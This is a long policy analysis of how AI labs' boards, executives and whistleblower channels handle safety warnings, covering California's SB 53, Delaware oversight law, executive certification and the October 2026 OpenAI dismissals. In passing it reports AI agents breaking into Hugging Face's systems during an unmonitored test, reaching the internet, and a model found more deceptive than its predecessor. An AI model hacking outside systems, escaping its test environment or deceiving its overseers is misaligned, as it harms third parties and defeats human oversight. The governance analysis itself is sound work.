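None of these routes is fast. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it then reviews whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems less than a week after a test was restarted. Risk reports are better suited to dangers that build up over months, such as a monitor becoming slightly less effective with each new model.

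### What directors must hear under SB 53

California law limits managers' ability to keep staff concerns from directors. Under SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1), a large frontier developer must share the concerns that staff raise through its anonymous channel, and the company's responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a concern accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

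The channel is for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. If the engineer tells only her team lead about the overnight test, the quarterly rule doesn't require anyone to tell the board.

Even a concern that qualifies may reach directors late. If they receive these reports every 13 weeks, a concern waits six and a half weeks on average. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six or seven weeks after a team first saw them exchanging messages. If someone on that team had used the channel the same day, the directors would have had about a one-in-two chance of hearing before the break-in. A company can tell directors about urgent concerns sooner, and Anthropic has promised to tell its board promptly about any confirmed breach of its policy that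 involves a material safety risk.

SB 53 does not require the directors to act on what they read. But each quarterly report leaves evidence that they received it, which could matter in a Delaware court.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware judges decide what their directors owe the company and its shareholders. The directors' duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million because some of its staff had paid doctors for referring patients. When shareholders sued the directors, Chancellor William Allen wrote in 1996 that a board must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing important information to it. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, and wrote that this kind of claim was possibly the hardest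 in corporate law to win.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. An honest mistake does not breach the duty.

For years such claims almost always failed, but in 2019 the same court let one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received test results showing the bacteria in its factories. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had to follow food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants, but the court said this did not show that the board had made any effort to oversee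 food safety. Directors must try to set up a system that informs them of the risks most critical to the business.

In 2021 Vice-Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. She found it plausible that Boeing's directors had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board.

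Both rulings came before trial, when a judge must assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true. Blue Bell's case then settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so no court established what the directors had actually known. Insurers, not the directors, paid Boeing's settlement.

The duty could apply to several labs because Anthropic, OpenAI's business and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, whereas SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas. A lab that sells little except AI models is much like Blue Bell, because a model that escapes control threatens the whole business. AI safety is less clearly critical to Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. But the duty could still apply to Alphabet, which in 2025 settled a shareholder suit over antitrust law by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee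 for it.

Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring the law than for taking a business risk that turns out badly. SB 53 may therefore influence directors more than its modest fines alone would. Once a law requires a lab to follow its safety framework and report serious incidents, directors who ignore warnings about either are ignoring a legal duty. No court seems to have ruled yet on such a claim involving a frontier developer.

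In 2023, Vice-Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that senior officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. At a lab, that duty could cover a head of research who hears that agents are reaching the internet and tells nobody.

Still, the duty is easiest to enforce against a board that does nothing, but all three labs have committees, councils or reports. A board that receives a risk report, discusses it for an hour and approves a dangerous launch has probably met its duty. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so they would recover little after a disaster that hurt the public but cost the company little.

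When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, she required the directors of its business to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The directors therefore could not cite revenue to justify knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

### What a signature adds

Researchers have studied executive sign-off most closely in financial reporting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An executive who wilfully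 certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

Chief executives can't check every figure, so many first ask subordinates to sign for their own parts. This may be the rule's most useful effect, because it makes someone ask the person who knows the answer. Before an executive at a lab approved a test, the head of monitoring might have to sign a statement that the monitors were on. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the monitors it already used on many training runs.

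Investors seemed to learn little when executives first had to vouch for their companies' accounts. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined share prices and trading around the deadline and found almost no reaction. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found small price rises at 42 bank holding companies, perhaps because a bank's accounts are harder for outsiders to judge. Both studies measured what investors believed, but executives might have become more careful without investors noticing.

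Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared the accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2005 and found that managers manipulated accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required executives to certify their companies' accounts. But managers relied more on business decisions that improved the reported results, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, and executives could truthfully certify those results. An executive at a lab who must certify that every released model is safe might similarly keep a doubtful model for internal use, where it could do just as much harm.

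Every listed company had to start signing at about the same time, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of signing from the effect of the scandals. Peter Iliev (2010) had a better design, comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold in the same law. The law also requires companies to assess their financial controls and have an auditor check them, but those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay this. Companies just above the threshold reported earnings more cautiously than those just below it, but they also had higher costs and their market value fell. Executives in both groups had to sign, so Iliev measured the effect of the checks rather than of the signature. The strongest evidence therefore supports having someone test the controls before the executive signs.

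A required signature is also a weak deterrent if nobody can prove what the signer knew. At HealthSouth, a hospital company, the finance chief certified false accounts in August 2002 and pleaded guilty the following March. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, had signed too. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five people who had served as his finance chief had pleaded guilty.

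The act of signing may make people more honest even without a threat, but the best-known paper supporting this was retracted in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. In the experiment it reported in 2012, people who signed a form before filling it in seemed to cheat less. The original researchers could not reproduce the result in 2020.

Britain took a different approach to its banks. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame because nobody could say who had been responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine a manager if something goes wrong in his area and he did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but dropped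 this before the regime began, so regulators must prove the manager did not.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many could not use their accounts for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, found that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had not made sure the main supplier was ready, although the bank relied on the supplier's assurances. It fined him £81,620 in 2023. An executive who approves a model because the safety team says monitoring "will be" in place by launch day would make much the same mistake. The penalty came five years after the failure and was small for someone in his position, so it may not deter other executives much.

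The authority evaluated the regime in 2020 by surveying and interviewing banks and insurers. About 95 per cent of the firms said that it had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group of firms outside the regime. Their answers support the claim that managers know what they are responsible for more strongly than the claim that banks became safer.

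The usual objection to sign-off is that it leads managers to accumulate paperwork. A manager who may have to show years later that he took reasonable steps has a motive to keep every email and commission unnecessary reviews. The British government seems to agree in part, since in 2025 it proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden. Bankers had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it fits the Nimrod safety case, a large document that three organisations produced and approved without anyone reading it properly. A lab could reduce the problem by asking an executive to sign off on a few checkable facts, such as the date staff last stopped a test run in a drill.

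Anthropic's directors have already signed a statement about AI risk that could cost them money. Directors are liable for material falsehoods in the document a company files before selling shares to the public, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then told them on 10 November 2026 that it had determined the threshold was met. Securities law may have made the company more careful to correct the earlier wording, though the company might have announced the change anyway.

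### What leaders did with what they knew

A fully informed executive can still make a choice that outsiders would reject. Suppose that launching a model on time is worth $200 million to a company. A disaster would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion. Launching is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent (200 ÷ 1,000), but for society as a whole only if the chance is below 2 per cent (200 ÷ 10,000). If a risk report raises the executive's estimate from 1 to 8 per cent, the expected harm to society now exceeds the benefit, but he still has a financial reason to launch.

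By contrast, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The test results showing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor had evidently reached people who could stop the launch.

This was an unusually easy case, however. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product. The new model had also done worse than the old one on the same measures, a comparison any executive can understand. A model that is no more deceptive than its predecessor but much better at hacking would be a harder case, because no single score would be worse. OpenAI had also just had to stop a model that reached the internet on 20 September, and launching a less obedient one a few weeks later would have been awkward. The company has not said whether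 the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or whether the board's committee took part.

Senior people at Anthropic removed a rule that might have forced the company to stop training. According to a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote in 2023 that its safety system implicitly required it to pause training if its models improved faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. From 2024 the policy had an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it still gave the company much less discretion than the version that replaced it on 24 February 2026.

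Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the public's safety depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It now promises to delay as needed if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.

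The argument is reasonable, but if every developer uses it at once, nobody stops. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

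Anthropic had also loosened a rule after a smaller breach. In 2024 it checked its own compliance and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between full sets of tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) gives the plausible reason that the shorter interval led to rushed, poorer testing. But a board that learns of a breach can end it by changing the rule, and the company's own reasons are then the only evidence of whether the new rule is better.

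Under its new policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold announced in November and the public version leaves out important information. But the company based its November determination on its expectations of future models. It does not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, although it calls this judgement uncertain, so the duty to get a review may not apply yet. The promise to delay does cover a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such evidence seems unlikely with OpenAI so close.

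On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

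Information from inside the company may have contributed to the delay. Earlier that month METR, after seeing Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had also recently gone public and was arguing for new laws, so it had other reasons to look careful. Its executives had removed a duty to pause, and their policy probably did not require the delay they chose.

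Many employees doubt that their leaders will choose well. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees at frontier developers said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profits first.

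OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company directly addressed the complaint about executives. The complaint comes from unnamed sources, and people who are content with their leaders have less reason to talk to a reporter.

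The employees' two complaints need different remedies. If executives are out of touch, better risk reports and direct access to engineers could help. If they understand the danger but put profits first, another report will change little. At least in public, the chief executives sound aware of the risks. Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry needs to slow down, though he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Staff who want training to stop may therefore disagree with him more about what to do than about how dangerous the models are.

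Amodei also proposed letting regulators block a company from training a model or using it internally if they find the risk unacceptable. Risk reports would then also go to regulators, who gain nothing from a launch.

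## Protected channels for staff concerns, and retaliation

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated the account in a letter to OpenAI. If it is right, the two employees had raised their concern through the ordinary route without success. To go further, they would have needed a way around those executives and protection from retaliation.

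### Who can use California's channel

California already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to fix it. SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, so an engineer who reveals that her company failed to do either is now reporting a breach of the law. A detailed framework therefore protects staff better than a vague one.

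Under SB 53, "covered employees", the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and must result from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk, such as the risk of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. These employees can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

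A large developer must send anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel a monthly update on what it has done about the report, and must pass reports to its directors each quarter. The monthly updates should make reporting feel less pointless. They also give an employee whose company has done nothing a reason to go to the attorney general. Companies must tell covered staff about these rights, either through workplace notices or in a yearly letter that each person acknowledges.

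It is unclear whether the engineer with the overnight log is a covered employee. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that a broad reading of the term could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and she might not learn the answer until after her employer has punished her.

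The law also sets a lower standard of belief for reporting than for protection from retaliation. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest suspicion and thin evidence could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if her manager identified her and demoted her. Warnings are most useful when a problem is new, but evidence is usually thin at that stage.

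In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) thinks staff would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and material, a harder test than in most whistleblower laws. LawAI considers the "reasonable cause" standard fairly generous and consistent with older Californian law. LawAI's reading seems closer to the text, since an employee does not have to prove the danger, but she does need good grounds for believing that more than 50 people could be hurt.

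An employee can sue if the company retaliates against her. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the company must pay her legal fees if she wins. Luskin criticizes the law for not specifying back pay or compensation, though LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages.

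California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. An engineer on that pay who was dismissed could therefore lose $245,000 to $317,000 of equity in a year, about 25 to 32 times the maximum fine.

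Suppose speaking up carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, which would cost an engineer $1 million in pay and equity. Her expected loss is $50,000. If she had an even chance of winning in court and recovering 80 per cent of that money, the law would reduce her expected loss to $30,000. If her employer instead reduced the chance of dismissal to 1 per cent, her expected loss would fall to $10,000 without a lawsuit.

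### Why the law stops where it does

Contractors have no clear protection under SB 53, although labs often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Lawmakers also removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. An evaluator who thinks a lab is ignoring a grave danger may therefore have to stay silent under a confidentiality agreement.

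The right to report catastrophic risks is also limited to certain kinds of danger. It does not cover an employee who expects 49 deaths caused by a model, hundreds of deaths in separate accidents, or a huge cyberattack that a human directs.

One reason for the limits is that the people responsible for a risk are likely to understand it best, so their reports should be better informed. That would help an attorney general's office with few AI specialists. Confidentiality is another plausible reason, because anyone entitled to approach the authorities might reveal details of a model or its safeguards.

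Neither reason justifies excluding a contractor who spends months testing a model, since he is well informed and already knows the confidential details. They are also weak reasons for restricting the internal channel, because the information stays in the company. A lab can open its own channel to everyone without waiting for the legislature.

Ganz and Koch object more broadly that SB 53 wrongly puts the heaviest burden on employees. A developer generally does not have to tell the state about a specific danger until harm has occurred, so an employee may have to risk her career to warn the state sooner. They also cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support such employees, ran the survey, so worried staff may have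 been more likely to answer. The attorney general's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

Much of the published criticism comes from this small group. LawAI has also featured Ganz's work, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

### European law and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders as well as employees, along with relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over a report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. The European AI Office opened a channel for insiders in November 2025, and the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

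The directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so in principle it does not cover dangers that are legal. But ignoring a serious danger would often breach the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. A Californian engineer can also send a report to Brussels, but if her employer then dismissed her in San Francisco, she would probably have to rely on American law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

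| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, applicants, helpers and relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law; for covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to a specific danger |
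| Going public | No protection under SB 53 | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger | Not the bill's main route, which is reporting to officials or inside the company |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |

The federal bill would help an employee who fears a danger below California's threshold. Unlike SB 53, it would also override agreements that force her to take a dispute to private arbitration. That could also matter to her colleagues, because arbitration usually keeps evidence out of public view.

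### What the labs publish about their channels

AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign asks AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy. AIWI was still campaigning a year later.

Anthropic has described parts of its channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, where they would stop someone from raising safety concerns.

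A published policy lets an employee find out, before she writes a report, who will read it. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of executives and company lawyers, preferably under the board. But even when the policy is well written, it's possible that nobody trusts the channel. To judge whether a channel works, outsiders would need to know how many reports it received, how many proved correct, how long each reporter waited for an answer, and how many of those who gave their names were still at the company a year later. AI labs do not appear to publish these figures.

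OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows that a company can have a reporting channel that its staff don't trust. In March, its board completed an inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct. The Washington Post reported that the inquiry had offered employees no confidential way to share information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Three months later, current and former employees publicly asked for an anonymous route to the board.

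Staff who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

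In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, accept open criticism and provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 later met some of these requests, but not the last.

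### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued inside the company for slower development or for models whose reasoning people can read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing on secrets, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their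 messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they shared no confidential information with outsiders and received no written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

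| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR and used unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed secrets first | No public details |
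| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access, opened one message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

Some facts favour the company. It had a real leak to investigate, and it had tolerated the three researchers' criticism for some time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak, who had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had also chosen him for the METR work when he was already complaining that METR would get too little access.

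Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at the same time and has not publicly identified any secret they revealed. It referred to a "pattern of misconduct" and a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but gave no details of either. Wang's stated reason is hard to reconcile with the company's later comment on it.

None of this establishes the motive. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation after a difficult summer.

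OpenAI had earlier disputes of this kind. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The number of cases does not prove retaliation, because a company with many outspoken safety staff will sometimes dismiss one for a legitimate reason. But employees cannot see the evidence in any of these cases.

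SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct. They were probably covered employees, but the law does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients of protected reports. Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive come closer to qualifying. California's general whistleblower law presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and those discussions apparently took place in August. But he was proposing that companies agree to avoid certain model designs, and a court would have to decide whether he was reporting a breach of the law or a specific danger, or only giving policy advice.

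Korbak's case shows another gap in protection. Safety researchers report problems as part of their ordinary work, and Ganz and Koch warn that some employers can argue that such reports do not count as whistleblowing. If that argument succeeds, safety researchers could have less protection than colleagues who discover a danger by chance.

No court or agency appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and neither side has announced a settlement. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, claiming public nuisance and unfair competition. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and heavily edited messages,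 according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He also receives whistleblower reports under SB 53, so an employee might be able to give him information that the company has not provided.

Whoever is right, other engineers who do not know which rule the three researchers broke cannot tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid all of them. The three researchers' warning that former colleagues are afraid to speak fits this, but it is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's personnel file.

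### Anonymity in a small team

A company can work out who wrote a report even if the report has no name on it. Suppose 200 people know about a new model, one in ten of them works on a particular training run, and a fifth of those were on shift when a monitor failed. A report about the failure then probably came from one of about four people (200 × 0.1 × 0.2).

A manager can narrow the suspects further by recalling who has complained. People often complain to their manager before turning to a protected channel, so he may already know who is worried. Suppose one of the four has complained and is ten times as likely as each of the others to have written the report. A manager who suspects her will be right about 77 per cent of the time (10 ÷ 13). In the other 23 per cent of cases, he may punish someone who reported nothing. Ganz and Koch therefore want the law to protect people whom an employer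 merely believes to be whistleblowers.

Removing the details would hide who wrote the report but make it useless to an investigator. An independent person could instead receive the full report and then order a wider review of the logs. If the review finds the failed monitor, the safety team can act on that finding without the manager learning that anyone complained. This works only if the lab regularly reviews logs for other reasons, since a sudden review would suggest that someone had complained.

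A mandatory report can also protect someone who raises a concern. If everyone on shift must send the safety office a short statement after a severe alert, the only person who writes that the run should have stopped does not stand out by sending one. Her team lead would have to read the statements to identify her, so the lab should not let him see them.

Investigators often need to question an employee who reports anonymously, and the company has to send that employee monthly updates. An outside hotline can make both possible by giving the employee a code for a private online mailbox, which she would be wise not to open on a company laptop. After October, OpenAI employees may also worry that tools that would hide a whistleblower's identity, such as disappearing messages, will make them look like leakers.

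### What makes people use a channel

Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40 per cent of fraud and internal audits exposed 16.5 per cent. The figures cover only fraud that was discovered, but they suggest that insiders notice things that routine checks miss.

For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of internal reports at roughly 1,000 listed American firms, provided by a company that runs hotlines for other businesses. Firms with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A firm whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average, which would put it ahead of about five in six firms, had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements.

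Every firm in the study already had a hotline, so the differences came from how much employees used it. Stubben and Welch could not show that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits, since a well-run company may have both employees who speak up and managers who break fewer laws. Many hotline reports also concern personnel matters, and a report that a model escaped its test environment may not resemble a complaint about expenses. Still, the result is evidence against treating a lack of reports as good news.

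In separate work on hotline records, the two found that managers confirmed second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones. A lab should therefore accept a report from someone who heard about the failed monitor from a colleague. Accepting such reports also makes the original witness harder to identify, because many more people could have heard about the failure than seen it.

American nuclear regulation tries to make staff willing to raise safety concerns. In May 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a policy on maintaining a "safety-conscious work environment", which says that employees should feel free to raise concerns. Managers should review each concern promptly, prioritize it by how serious the danger is, and tell the person who raised it what they did. The policy is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids plant operators and their contractors from punishing staff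 who raise safety concerns. Workers can also go directly to the commission.

The commission wrote the policy while it was dealing with Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, found that the crew of one reactor was moving all of the reactor's fuel to a storage pool too soon after shutdown. The rules required a 250-hour wait, but the crew sometimes began after about 65 hours. A shorter wait saved money because the owner, Northeast Utilities, had to buy electricity elsewhere while the reactor was off. Galatis pressed his managers about the practice for well over a year before he went to the commission, where some staff had known about it for years. He appeared on the cover of *Time* in March 1996.

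By that spring all three of Millstone's reactors were shut because of safety problems. A commission review found that the station had not tolerated dissent for several years. In October the commission ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent firm, approved by the commission, to check that the plan was working. The firm interviewed staff, examined individual cases and reported in public. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, both with the commission's permission, but the third never restarted.

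Millstone is a single case, and employees who knew their jobs depended on a restart had a reason to tell the inspectors that things had improved. But Millstone's managers had a much stronger motive to earn their employees' trust than a $10,000 fine would have given them.

Millstone's managers also began to review proposed punishments to check whether the employee had raised a safety concern. The commission recommended such reviews to the whole industry in 2005. At an AI lab, the reviewer could be someone outside the employee's line of management who has access to the evidence and the power to delay a dismissal.

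After a disputed dismissal, the commission can write to the operator without waiting for proof of retaliation and ask how the operator is making sure that other employees keep raising concerns. OpenAI could have answered such a letter in October without revealing anything about the three researchers, but no American regulator of AI has a comparable programme.

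## How legal exposure changes what people investigate and write down

Protection from retaliation may persuade an engineer to write down what she saw. Her employer might still prefer that she didn't, because a written warning is evidence of what the company knew and when. A company that must disclose the safety problems it finds can also avoid having anything to disclose by not looking for them.

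### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers distrust a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a danger or never ran a test. Mandatory disclosure stops firms from hiding bad results, which makes testing less valuable to them, so fewer firms pay for it.

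Suppose a firm makes a profit of zero on a product it has not tested. A test costs 2 and has a 0.3 chance of finding a danger. Publishing a good result earns the firm 6, and publishing a bad one costs it 10. If the firm may keep bad results quiet, testing is worth

0.7 × 6 − 2 = 2.2

If it must publish them, testing is worth

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 − 2 = −0.8

so it does not test, and nobody learns anything.

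Customers' suspicion widens the gap. Suppose that under the voluntary rule, a silent firm loses 1 in sales. Testing is then worth 1.9 and not testing −1, so the advantage of testing grows from 2.2 to 2.9. Under the mandatory rule, customers can assume that a silent firm doesn't know, so the firm loses no sales by staying ignorant.

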